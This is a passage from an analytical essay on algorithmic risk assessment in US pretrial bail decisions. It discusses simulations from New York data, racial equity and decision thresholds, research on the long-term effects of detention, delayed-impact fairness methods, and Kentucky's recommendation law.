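A court that wanted to jail fewer people would also have to release some whom judges now jail. The researchers simulated this by ranking all defendants by predicted risk and jailing those at highest risk first. For defendants whom judges had jailed, they estimated the missing outcomes from similar defendants who had been released. The 2018 version reports that missed court dates could fall by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no change in missed dates. The working paper's figures differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. For every 1,000 defendants, the results are roughly as follows:

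| Rule | People jailed | People who miss court | Change in immediate utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' decisions | 264 | 113 | 0 |
| Model, same jailing rate | 264 | 85 | +28 |
| Model, same rate of missed dates | 154 | 113 | +110c |

Both versions raise immediate utility for any positive value of c, so a court would need to decide how bad detention is only to choose between them. Here c is the harm of one detention measured in missed court dates, not in violent crimes. The version with less jailing is better if c is above about 0.25. Kleinberg and colleagues put the average jail stay in New York at about two months. Anyone who thinks two months in jail is worse than a missed hearing would set c above 1, and the best rule would then never jail anyone to secure attendance, however accurate the model was.

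The gains would be smaller but still substantial even if every defendant whom the most lenient judges would jail were certain to miss court if released. Under that harsh assumption about the filled-in outcomes, the reduction in missed court dates would be about 14%, or 58.3% of the main estimate, and the reduction in jailing would be about 19%, or 44.2% of its main estimate. With the jailing rate held fixed, most of the benefit comes from detaining high-risk people whom judges released, and their outcomes are on record.

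The researchers found smaller gains in a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties. The model could reduce the combined total of missed court dates and new arrests by 18.8%, or reduce jailing by 24.5%. These data do not identify judges, so the researchers could not run the check based on judges' leniency.

Part of the explanation seems to be that judges are inconsistent. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which defendants judges would jail, without using any data on who missed court. Following its predictions produced roughly half the improvement that came from ranking defendants by risk. The second model could only have beaten the judges by leaving out whatever made them depart from their usual practice, such as a defendant's manner in the courtroom, so those departures did more harm than good on average. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add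 that judges were too ready to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and too strict with low-risk people whose current charge was serious.

All of these gains come from simulations in which judges follow the model in every case. Kleinberg and colleagues write that only experimental pilots could establish the real effect. Trials with real judges, including one in Dane County, Wisconsin, have so far had less encouraging results.

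### Omitted payoffs

A model can predict missed court dates better than judges do and still lead to worse decisions if judges also have other aims. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. They studied bail because the law gives judges a narrow aim there. They warn that it would be "foolish" to draw the same conclusion about sentencing, where judges have other aims that the data do not measure.

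Even at bail hearings, judges may worry about violence as well as attendance. Ranking defendants by their risk of missing court, while jailing the same share of them, would also have reduced new arrests by 11.1% and arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. A model trained on those three crimes could have cut arrests for them by 57.3%, while still leading to fewer missed court dates than the judges' decisions did. The goals did not conflict much because people at high risk of one outcome tended to be at high risk of the others.

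Judges may also care about racial equity. Black and Hispanic people made up about 82% of defendants and 88.9% of those judges jailed. They would have made up 90.1% of those jailed if the model had made the decisions at the same jailing rate. Kleinberg and colleagues then constrained the rule without changing the predictions. They ranked each racial group separately and stopped jailing Black and Hispanic defendants once the model had jailed as many from each group as the judges had. This preserved almost all of the reduction in missed court dates. A stricter version kept each minority group's share of the jail population no higher than its share of defendants, which is close to statistical parity, and still led to fewer missed court dates than the judges' decisions.

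As in Broward, parity performed worse than an unconstrained rule that used the same predictions, but in New York the loss was smaller than the model's advantage over the judges. The judges' decisions were also a poor standard of racial fairness. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct in each racial group. It attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between White and Black defendants in New York City to the disparate impact of release decisions, and the rest to differences in risk.

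The number of Black and Hispanic New Yorkers in jail could fall much further if the city used better predictions to jail fewer people. Judges jailed about 235 Black and Hispanic people for every 1,000 defendants. With the model's predictions, jailing only 154 people of any race per 1,000 defendants would have kept missed court dates at the same level. Even if all 154 were Black or Hispanic, a third fewer Black and Hispanic people would be in jail, although the racial gap in detention rates would be very wide.

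Other aims are harder to rule out. Judges might avoid jailing people with jobs or children, and the New York data include neither detail. Kleinberg and colleagues offer indirect evidence from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received bail guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges changed their decisions, whereas judges who were already balancing their aims correctly should have ignored the guidelines. This seems to me a weak general test, because a judge might follow official guidelines out of deference or to avoid blame.

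Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a reanalysis of the same New York data that supports a more limited claim. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) made weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes about risk. Outcomes improved when a model's decisions replaced the judges' where those mistakes occurred. The effect of replacing every decision was ambiguous and depended on the policymaker's assumed aims.

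### Accurate prediction, with equity in the thresholds

The constrained simulations kept one set of predictions and changed only how the court used them. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and two colleagues (2018) defend this as a general principle. They argue that a preference for fairness should not change the choice of predictor, though it may justify different thresholds for different groups. Three of the four also worked on the New York study.

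As with later harm, a planner who adds an extra weight w(g) to the harm of detaining members of group g, perhaps because of past discrimination, changes the threshold to c + w(g) but not the risk estimate p(X). A planner who wants to detain a fixed share of each group also needs the most accurate score, because a less accurate one would be worse at identifying each group's riskiest members.

Hiding race from the model can therefore be a mistake. *Algorithmic Fairness* reports an example from college admissions in which including race could increase both equity and efficiency. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, by Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, extends the argument. It concludes that a planner who builds the algorithm herself should train it the same way whatever her views on equity, and should use even biased data as long as they contain some signal.

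The conclusion depends on what the outcome measures. If police were 1.5 times as likely to make an arrest for any given offence when the offender was Black, the ranking within each racial group would still be correct, and a higher threshold for Black defendants could offset the extra arrests. But if enforcement also varies between neighbourhoods, the ranking within each group may be wrong, and changing the thresholds cannot fix that. Using missed court dates as the outcome largely avoids this problem, although a defendant who misses a date may just as easily have forgotten it as fled.

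The planner must also be free to choose the thresholds. Race-specific thresholds face constitutional obstacles, and judges rather than the score's designers usually make the final decision. A designer who cannot change the thresholds can pursue equity only through the score itself, and might then have good reason to accept a less accurate score.

Finally, the argument assumes that the effects of each decision are known. Kleinberg and colleagues defend this assumption for bail on the grounds that a person in jail can't flee. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* with the example of an umbrella. Umbrellas certainly keep people dry, so deciding whether to carry one requires only a forecast of rain. The effects of detention on a person's later work or offending, which the research in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade examines, are less certain.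 So are the effects of supervised release and text-message reminders, which may help most when a person's risk is only moderate. If the score also changes whom police arrest or how defendants behave, the risks it was built to estimate will change too.

### The city's own release assessment

New York's judges already had a simple score during the years that Kleinberg and colleagues studied. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA), a non-profit that interviews defendants before their first hearing, gave judges a recommendation based on a six-item checklist. The simulated gains are therefore improvements on the decisions of judges who had that checklist, however much they used it.

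The New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA) replaced its previous assessment in November 2019, partly to improve its accuracy with more recent data, according to *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson, 2020). CJA and its partners, which included the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York and the data firm Luminosity, chose a points system with public factors and weights over boosted trees. Everyone starts with 25 points and can lose points for eight factors, according to CJA's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026). A person loses six points for a warrant issued in the past year for missing court, five for having no address, and three each for having a pending case and having no phone number. The recommendation depends on the score and the most serious charge.

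| Score | Share who attend every court date | Misdemeanour | Nonviolent felony | Violent felony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–25 | 83–96% | Release | Release | Release |
| 16–18 | 72% | Release | Release | Consider all options |
| 12–15 | 62% | Release | Consider all options | Consider all options |
| 0–11 | 30–48% | Release not recommended | Release not recommended | Release not recommended |

"Release" here means release without bail or supervision. The system uses a single prediction with separate thresholds, as *Algorithmic Fairness* recommends, but the thresholds vary by charge instead of race. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, describe the thresholds as an allowance for what judges will accept. They do not reflect a higher risk of missing court among people charged with violent felonies, who are more likely than others to return.

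In May 2025, CJA published a new validation study, Kitzmiller and Gewirtz's *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment*. Goh and colleagues report its main results, from cases in 2022 and 2023. The assessment's AUC was 0.796, and 90% of the released defendants whom it had recommended for release attended every court date. It recommended release for 85% of Black, 86% of Hispanic and 81% of White defendants. The AUC is higher than that of the boosted trees, but the two figures come from different periods and different groups of released defendants, so they do not show that the points system predicts better. The 90% figure is also affected by selective labels, because it covers only people whom judges released, some of whom may have been under supervision that helped them attend.

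These results measure predictions rather than judges' decisions, which Goh and colleagues examined in 251,917 first hearings from 2021 to 2023. When the assessment recommended release, judges released defendants without conditions in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases. For nonviolent felonies, the rate was 72% in the Bronx but about 40% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island.

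Judges' decisions differed by race even though the assessment's recommendations were similar across races. Among people charged with violent felonies and recommended for release, judges released without conditions 43% of White defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 26% of Black defendants. The gap between Black and White defendants narrowed from 17 to 9 percentage points once the researchers adjusted for factors such as criminal history and housing. Goh and colleagues conclude that judges give too much weight to these factors, which the assessment already counts.

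Judges may also depart from recommendations because they care about outcomes the score does not predict, known as omitted payoffs. They followed only 11% of release recommendations for violent felonies involving firearms, even though people facing felony weapons charges are more likely than others to return to court. The judges may have misjudged the risk of absence, or they may have been trying to prevent shootings. New York law does not allow detention for public safety, but since 2022 it has required judges to consider a defendant's history of using or possessing firearms. If judges are worried about safety, a more accurate forecast of court attendance would give them little reason to decide differently.

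The study cannot show how often judges read the recommendations, so the assessment may not have influenced their decisions even when they agreed with it. The study compares decisions with recommendations and does not estimate how many missed court dates or jail stays the revised assessment has prevented. The reductions of 24.7% and 41.9% are still estimates of what New York could gain if its judges followed a model, and no such reductions have been measured in the city's courts.

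## Philadelphia and Miami-Dade: the effects of detention years later

The simulated gains in New York were calculated as if each jail stay did a fixed amount of harm that ended with the case. Jail may affect a person for years, but comparing jailed and released defendants can't show this, because judges tend to jail people who were already more likely to get into trouble. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) overcame this problem in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, a study of Philadelphia and Miami-Dade. They had court records on more than 420,000 defendants and matched over 300,000 of them to federal tax records.

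### Comparing lenient and strict judges

As in New York, the judge who sets a defendant's bail is assigned largely by chance, and some judges detain many more people than others. Suppose that strict judges detain 50 of every 100 defendants, lenient judges detain 40, and their caseloads are otherwise alike. If 1.4 more of every 100 defendants are convicted under the strict judges, the ten additional detentions must account for the difference, an average of 0.14 convictions per detention. Dobbie and colleagues made a more elaborate version of this calculation. They measured each judge's leniency from the judge's other cases in the same year and compared only defendants who came before the same court at about the same time. They counted anyone who spent at least three days in jail as detained.

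In *The US Pretrial System*, Dobbie and Yang (2021) set out the three conditions the method depends on. First, which judge a defendant gets must change the chance of detention. Second, it must affect the defendant's later life only through detention. Third, it must be true that a more lenient judge would release any defendant whom a strict judge would release.

Even if all three hold, the estimates apply only to marginal defendants, whom some judges would jail and others release. They made up about 13% of the sample and were much more likely than other defendants to face misdemeanour or nonviolent charges. The estimates are therefore weak evidence about the effects of detaining someone charged with armed robbery whom every judge would detain. But marginal defendants are the people whose treatment is most likely to change when a court adopts a score or moves its threshold slightly.

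### Convictions, crime and work

| Outcome | Effect of detention (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Found guilty | +14.0 |
| Pleaded guilty | +10.8 |
| Missed a court date | −15.6 |
| Rearrested before the case ended | −18.9 |
| Rearrested after the case ended | +12.1 |
| In formal work three to four years later | −9.4 |

The figure for guilty pleas comes from *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018), the American Economic Association's summary of the article. Pleas account for most of the additional convictions. A defendant who has already spent time in jail can often go home at once by pleading guilty for a sentence of time served, while a released defendant can wait for a better offer or a dismissal. Dobbie and colleagues found only a small, statistically insignificant effect on incarceration after trial, which fits this explanation.

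Detention prevented some crime while it lasted, but detained defendants were more likely than released ones to be arrested again afterwards. Dobbie and colleagues conclude that detention had no net effect on future crime. They suggest that people who lose their place in the labour market are more likely to offend. Some of the later arrests may instead reflect closer police attention to people with a new conviction.

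The employment estimate is large but uncertain. Dobbie and Yang (2021), in *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention*, report that 37.8% of detained defendants had any formal earnings three to four years after arrest, so the estimated fall of 9.4 points is about a quarter of that rate. The standard error is 5.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 2. The evidence is somewhat firmer that detention reduced the share of people receiving the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The estimated fall is 10.5 points, with a standard error of 4.9.

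Dobbie and Yang also estimate that a detained person loses about $29,000 in earnings and benefits over a working life. This figure is much less certain because it assumes that annual losses measured three to four years after arrest continue unchanged for decades, and because the largest of those losses, $948 a year in earnings, has a standard error of $1,128.

### Adding up costs and benefits

According to Dobbie and colleagues, detaining a typical marginal defendant costs society between $55,143 and $99,124 more than it saves. Yang (2018) breaks down a nearly identical total in *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, a set of slides for a judges' conference.

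| Item | Estimated cost of one detention |
|---|---|
| Loss of freedom | $158 to $2,015 |
| Lost earnings | $18,960 |
| Lost tax credits and unemployment insurance | $10,041 |
| Jail | $288 |
| Net increase in future crime | $26,123 to $70,104 |
| Fewer missed court dates | −$185 |

The largest item is a net increase in crime, although the study's main finding is that detention had no net effect on crime. Both could be true if the later crimes were more costly than those that detention prevented, but the total would then depend on the dollar values the researchers assigned to different crimes. Without the crime item, the total cost is about $30,000, nearly all of it from imprecise estimates of lost earnings and benefits. The total also leaves out any deterrent effect on people who have not been arrested, and the care that detained people would have given their families.

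A court can instead use the percentages directly in the formula for utility. For every 100 marginal defendants it detains, it prevents about 19 people from being arrested before their cases end. If the court counted only these arrests, it would gain from detention if c, the harm of one detention, were below 0.19, meaning that it would accept about five detentions to prevent one arrest. But about 12 more people are then arrested later. If the court counts early and late arrests equally, the net benefit is only 0.07 arrests prevented per detention, and detaining these defendants makes sense only if preventing one arrest is worth about 15 detentions. This calculation leaves out any lost work or additional convictions. It is also rough, because it treats each person arrested again as one crime and both estimates are uncertain.

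### Doubts about the method

One judge might be stricter than a colleague on drug cases but more lenient on assaults, so that neither is more lenient overall. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) describes a test for patterns in the data that could not occur if the method's assumptions held. When applied to another set of Philadelphia bail cases, collected by Megan Stevenson, the test rejected the assumptions for three of the four types of crime.

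This weakens the case for relying on the exact numbers from Philadelphia and Miami-Dade, but the test doesn't show how far off they are or in which direction. Dobbie and Yang accept that the condition about lenient and strict judges is unlikely to hold exactly, but they cite research showing that the method can still recover a weighted average of the effects on different defendants if the condition holds on average. The condition that judges affect defendants only through detention may also fail. For instance, a strict judge might set bail that a family can only just pay, leaving the defendant free but the household in debt.

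Stevenson (2016) estimated a smaller effect on convictions using Philadelphia data. Detention made people 5.3 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, about half the effect that Dobbie and colleagues found across Philadelphia and Miami-Dade. It also added $128 in court fees and 140 days to the average sentence. For misdemeanours, it raised the chance of conviction by 8 points. In both studies, detention increased convictions, mostly through guilty pleas. The effects on Black and White defendants were similar in size.

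### Harris County and more recent studies

In *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017) used hundreds of thousands of misdemeanour cases from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, to compare detained and released defendants who matched on initial bail amount, offence, demographic details and criminal history. The detained defendants were more likely to commit crimes in future. Earlier researchers had overstated the harm because they adjusted for fewer of these details. Unrecorded differences could still explain part of the remaining gap, so Heaton and colleagues ran a second analysis that used the timing of cases as a source of variation in who stayed in jail. The results supported a causal explanation.

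Heaton and colleagues concluded that releasing more people could increase public safety in Harris County, whereas detention was found to have no net effect on crime in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade. The Harris County study's focus on misdemeanours may explain some of the difference. Detention prevents crime in the community only while the person is in jail, and misdemeanour cases tend to be short, so detention has less early benefit to offset its later harm.

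Harris County later stopped requiring cash bail for most misdemeanours. APPR's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2025* summarises a report by Bass-Patel of Duke University's law school on cases before and after the change. The share of misdemeanour defendants who avoided jail before trial rose from under 40% to about 90%. The repeat arrest rate stayed at around 23%. Guilty pleas fell from 68% of cases in 2015 to 24% in 2023, while dismissals rose from 31% to 74%. These shifts would be expected if being jailed had led people to plead guilty, but the report has no comparison county, and the pandemic and changes in prosecution happened in the same years.

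Nguyen (2026), in *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*, reports that on 5 October 2026 a federal judge refused to end the 2019 settlement behind the policy. The judge ruled that the state's attorney general and four county judges had asked too late, so the decision adds no evidence about the policy's effects.

*Locked up and awaiting trial* (DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque, 2025) studied people admitted to jail in 2017 and 2018. It compared people held for more than seven days with people held for a day or less, based on how each group's criminal activity changed from before the charge to after it. APPR reports that the longer stay raised the odds of a missed court date or an arrest by about 50%, and the odds of conviction by 36%. If 20% of people would otherwise have missed court or been arrested, a 50% increase in the odds would raise that share to about 27%. The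 comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed in similar ways if they had spent the same time in jail, which is less convincing than relying on the near-random assignment of judges.

Some recent evidence favours detention, at least in the short run. During the Covid pandemic, California set bail at zero for most misdemeanours and less serious felonies. Researchers at the Public Policy Institute of California found that over the next ten weeks the chance of a new arrest within 30 days rose by 8.2 percentage points, from an earlier average of 14.6%. Most of the increase came in the first six days after the original arrest, when many of these people would previously have been in jail. The 30-day figures include crime that detention prevents in that period but not any crime it causes later, so the result doesn't conflict with the estimates from Philadelphia and Miami-Dade.

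### Later harm and the threshold

In the long-run formula, later harm h(X) raises the threshold from c to c + h(X). With c = 0.2 and h = 0.08, the threshold rises from 20% to 28%. A court that considers only immediate utility would detain a defendant with a 25% risk and count a gain of 0.05 crimes. If it also counts later harm, the same detention is a loss of 0.03 crimes, so the court should release the defendant. The 0.08 is hypothetical, but it is smaller than the 0.12 additional later arrests per detention that Dobbie and colleagues found.

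Better prediction can make this mistake less common, though it doesn't correct it. If a score could separate people into those almost certain to offend and those almost certain not to, hardly anyone would have a risk between 20% and 28%, and a court that ignored later harm would make nearly the same decisions as one that considered it. Existing scores are far less accurate than this and leave many people with middling risks.

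Differences in h can also change which defendant a court should detain first. Suppose one defendant has a 30% risk and would lose a job and a home in jail, so h = 0.15, while another has a 25% risk and h = 0.02. With c = 0.2, the court should release the riskier defendant, because 0.30 is below 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35, and detain the other, because 0.25 is above 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22. Raji and colleagues draw the same distinction between ranking people by risk and ranking them by how much a decision would improve outcomes.

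In practice the two rankings may often agree. In Philadelphia and Miami-Dade, the effects of detention on work and benefits were larger for people with no offences in the past year, who also tend to have lower risk scores. If the people who would suffer most from jail are also the least likely to offend, a court that ranks defendants by risk will release many of the right people, though it will still detain too many if it sets the threshold at c.

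### Harm that grows with the detention rate

So far h(X) has covered harm that depends on the person detained. A community may also suffer more from each detention when many of its members are already in jail, because fewer relatives are left to earn money or look after children. A court's best thresholds can then differ between groups even if it places no separate value on equality.

Let s(g) be the share of all defendants who come from community g, and D(g) the share of that community's defendants whom the court detains. Let H(D) be the shared harm per defendant when the detention rate is D, with the same function for every community. Then

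long-run utility = E[d(X) (p(X) − c − h(X))] − Σ s(g) H(D(g))

where the sum runs over communities. Detaining one more person from community g adds H′(D(g)) to the shared harm, where H′ is the rate at which H rises with D. The court should therefore detain someone when

p(X) ≥ c + h(X) + H′(D(g))

If H′ increases with the detention rate, a community with more high-risk defendants will have a higher threshold. In the following example, c + h = 0.2 for everyone and H′(D) = 0.2D. When half of a community's defendants are in jail, the next detention therefore does additional harm equivalent to 0.1 crimes.

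| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Risks spread evenly between | 0% and 40% | 0% and 25% |
| Share detained at a 20% threshold | 50% | 20% |
| Best threshold | 26.7% | 22.2% |
| Share detained at the best threshold | 33.3% | 11.1% |

The court uses the same harm function, H, for both communities but sets different thresholds, and the result is not statistical parity. The gap in detention rates narrows from 30 percentage points to 22, while the ratio of the two rates rises from 2.5 to 3. The result depends on the shape of H. If each detention caused the same shared harm whatever the rate, all thresholds would rise by the same amount. If the first few detentions caused most of the shared harm, community A would have the lower threshold.

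Nobody has measured well how pretrial detention affects poverty and employment across a whole county. Dobbie and Yang compared US counties and found that a 10-percentage-point rise in the detention rate between 2000 and 2009 was associated with a 1.41-point rise in the poverty rate and a 2.06-point fall in the employment rate. The association was typically stronger for the groups most exposed to detention, such as working-age Black people. They call the analysis exploratory. A response in *Comments and Discussion* (2021), published with the paper, notes that places that detain many people before trial may also convict and imprison more people, which could account for some of the pattern.

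Detention may also harm children, since more than half of the people detained before trial have a child under 18. In counties where the detention rate was 10 points higher in 1990, children from low-income families ranked 0.66 percentiles lower in the income distribution more than 20 years later. The pattern did not differ systematically by race, according to a Cato Institute brief (2022). In a 2024 study listed by APPR, Luck found that mortality rose with jail incarceration among both Black and White county residents. These comparisons suggest that detention also harms people other than those in jail. They don't establish that each detention does more harm where the rate is already high, which would have to be true to justify different thresholds.

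### From detention to a higher score

Detention can also raise a person's next risk score. A defendant who pleads guilty to get out of jail has a new conviction, and most tools count past convictions. If that person is arrested again, the score will be higher than if the first judge had released them, which makes another detention more likely.

A rough calculation shows how strong this feedback might be. Suppose detention raises the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, as Dobbie and colleagues estimate. Suppose also that half of the people convicted as a result are arrested again, and that the additional conviction raises their chance of detention by 30 percentage points. Every 100 detentions would then lead to about two more at the next arrest (100 × 0.14 × 0.5 × 0.3). The effect is modest for the average marginal defendant. It would be stronger in places where police arrest people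 more often for the same behaviour, because an old conviction would count against residents more often.

Release can raise later scores too. Defendants who are free before trial can miss court or be arrested again, and tools such as the PSA count past failures to appear. In Philadelphia and Miami-Dade, detention prevented missed court dates slightly more often than it caused convictions. On net, detention could therefore raise or lower later scores, depending on how heavily a tool weights each kind of record.

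Accuracy tests can't distinguish between these possibilities. If someone loses a job because of a conviction and unemployment leads to crime, the higher score correctly reflects a risk that the earlier detention helped to create. If the conviction changes only the person's record, the score is too high for that person, but the error may not be visible in results for everyone with the same number of convictions. Raji and colleagues recommend estimating what would happen under each possible decision, so that people don't mistake the results of past decisions for fixed facts about a person. They also warn that scores based on data collected before an organisation adopted an effective measure, such as court-date reminders, can overestimate risk.

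### The net burden on Black communities

In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argued that an algorithm should be judged by its long-term effects on racial stratification, and in particular by the net burden that the resulting coercion places on a racial minority. That burden includes harm to the people detained and spillovers on families and neighbourhoods. An algorithm with equal error rates across racial groups could still fail this test.

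The test measures net burden, so it also includes the crimes that detention prevents. As in Broward, many victims come from the defendants' own communities, so a court that released more Black defendants for the sake of racial justice could expose other Black people to violence. Residents of a neighbourhood with many shootings might reasonably want dangerous people detained. But if detention causes later crime, the victims are likely to live there too.

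Suppose a defendant's community bears all the harm of a detention, c + h, and a share v of the victims of the crimes prevented belong to that community. Detention then benefits the community only if the defendant's risk is at least (c + h)/v. With c + h = 0.28 and v = 0.8, the threshold is 35%. Detaining someone with a 30% risk would be a small gain for society (0.30 − 0.28 = 0.02) but a loss for the community (0.8 × 0.30 − 0.28 = −0.04). A court applying the net-burden test to each decision would therefore release someone whom a court that cares equally about all victims would detain.

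The evidence from Philadelphia and Miami-Dade is more informative about minor charges than serious ones. Detaining marginal defendants, whose charges are mostly nonviolent, may prevent too little crime before trial to outweigh the later arrests, convictions and lost work. It could easily harm their communities on balance. For people charged with serious violence, detention could prevent much more harm, and the judge comparisons provide little evidence of how jail affects them.

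### What parity does to a group's later position

Since immediate utility leaves out later effects, one might conclude that courts should impose statistical parity to protect disadvantaged groups in the long run. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed with a model of bank lending that this does not follow. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises after repaying a loan and falls after defaulting, while people who don't get a loan keep the same score. The average change in a group's score is

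Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the average change in their scores.

For example, in a hypothetical group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. Repayment raises an applicant's score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment exceeds two-thirds. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it lends only when the chance exceeds 80%.

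| Share of the group given loans | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 20%, the bank's own choice | +10.5 |
| 50% | +12.75 |
| 70% | +0.75 |
| 80% | −5.25 |

Parity requires the bank to lend to the disadvantaged group at the same rate as to a more creditworthy group. If the shared rate is 50%, parity helps the disadvantaged group, because the bank had been turning away people who would have benefited. At 70% the group's average score hardly changes, and at 80% it falls, because many of the additional borrowers default. The shared rate depends on the other group's size and creditworthiness, so it may not help the group that parity is supposed to help.

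Liu and colleagues prove that requiring equal lending rates, whether among all applicants or only among those who would repay, can cause improvement, stagnation or decline. The bank's own rule never causes decline in their model, as long as every loan that is profitable on average also helps the borrower on average. Fairness constraints do better if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, since some of the additional borrowers are then safer than they look. Experiments with credit scores from 2003 were in line with the theory. Liu and colleagues suggest that if the effect of loans on borrowers is known, the bank could choose the lending rule that raises the group's average score the most while keeping its losses within a limit. In the example, the bank would lend only to people with at least a 70% chance of repaying.

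The model's logic applies to courts, but some of its assumptions do not. Release corresponds to receiving a loan, so the people turned away are in jail, which affects them considerably. Liu and colleagues explain how to add an effect for people who are not selected. Their results still hold if the advantage of being selected grows with the score and the decision-maker's preferred rule does not lower the group's average. The first condition fits the evidence that detention has larger effects on people without recent offences. The second is doubtful for a court, because everyone it jails may lose work or acquire a conviction, and the group's average could fall even under the rule with the highest immediate utility.

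Lending and bail also differ in who is harmed by too many loans or releases. Too many loans hurt the borrowers themselves, so a bank can find the right lending rate for a group by tracking the group's credit scores. Release usually benefits the defendant, so a measure based only on defendants' later work and convictions would favour releasing almost everyone. A model of bail therefore needs a separate term for harm to victims.

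### Constraining delayed effects directly

Liu and colleagues assume that the bank already knows how each loan affects a borrower. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) removes this assumption with a method called ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness). ELF uses data on what an earlier model predicted about each person and how that person fared afterwards, such as an applicant's savings rate two years after the bank's decision. The designer sets a minimum average outcome for a disadvantaged group, and ELF looks for the most accurate model that meets it.

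The data show what happened under the earlier model, so ELF has to estimate what would happen under a new one by weighting each past outcome. If the new model would make a given prediction for a certain kind of person twice as often as the earlier one did, ELF gives the outcome twice the weight. It uses part of the data to choose a candidate model and the rest to test whether the group's average outcome would meet the minimum, with a margin for statistical error. If the candidate fails, ELF returns "No Solution Found". The designer can set the acceptable probability of wrongly approving a model, for example at 5%. Unlike parity, the constraint applies to the later outcome itself. A court could in principle use it to require that defendants from a heavily policed neighbourhood be no less likely to have work three years later.

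Such a court would need past decisions that varied among similar people, because the weights are undefined for a decision that the earlier system never made. Differences between judges provide some of this variation, but judges also respond to things that aren't in the records. If they jail the defendants who seem most troubled, ELF would count some of those defendants' later unemployment as an effect of jail. Near-random assignment of judges can correct for this only among marginal defendants.

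The guarantee also requires that the world has not changed since the data were collected. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for effects that take years to appear. It could fail badly for bail. In Harris County, a model fitted to misdemeanour cases from before the change in bail policy would have estimated the effects of detention under a system that no longer existed. ELF also treats each person's outcome as independent of everyone else's. That is reasonable for many loans, but it rules out the possibility that a detention does more harm in a neighbourhood where many people are already in jail.

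## Kentucky, New Jersey and Illinois: pretrial release under three laws

A method such as ELF is useful only to someone who can choose the decision rule, and in most American courts no one fully has that power. A judge receives a score, along with any advice the law attaches to it, and then decides. The effect of a score therefore depends heavily on the surrounding law, which three states have changed in different ways. Kentucky told judges how to respond to a score they already had. New Jersey adopted the PSA while almost abolishing money bail, the sum a defendant must pay or pledge to leave jail before trial. Illinois abolished money bail completely.

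### Kentucky: an old score and a new recommendation

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the version used from March 2011 to July 2013, which had twelve yes-or-no questions and a scale from 0 to 24 points. Having another case pending at the time of the new charge added seven points, while a prior felony conviction added only one. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges heard the risk level but not the score.

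In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature passed House Bill 463 (HB 463), partly to reduce the cost of the state's jails. The law required judges to consider a defendant's risk level. It recommended no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The change was potentially large, because about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, and just before the law judges had released only 32% of those defendants without money bail.

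HB 463 did not change the risk score, so the score was as accurate after the law as before it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. The study compared the change in bail decisions for lower-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. Decisions to set no money bail rose by about half in the lower-risk group. They rose by about 40% close to the cut-off, where a score of 13 brought the recommendation and a score of 14 did not.

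Part of that increase might have come from judges who began to consider the risk levels only when the law required it. To estimate how often judges had already used the levels, Albright compared decisions for scores of 5 and 6, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. The comparison suggested that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, Albright attributes a rise of 30% to 40% near the cut-off to the recommendation alone. As a second check, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, and whom any judge could see were low-risk. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

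Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shifted blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the judge's mistake, whereas nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. A judge who follows the legislature's advice can share the blame with the legislature. In a simplified version of this model, which treats money bail as detention, a judge counts each crime by a released defendant as 1 + b, where b is the personal cost of being blamed. The judge then detains when

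p(X) (1 + b) ≥ c, or p(X) ≥ c / (1 + b)

With c = 0.3 and b = 1, the judge detains anyone with a risk of at least 15%, half the threshold that the public interest would justify. If a recommendation lowers b to 0.5, the threshold rises to 20%, even though the judge has learned nothing new about any defendant. A more accurate score would improve p(X) without changing b.

### From bail decisions to release

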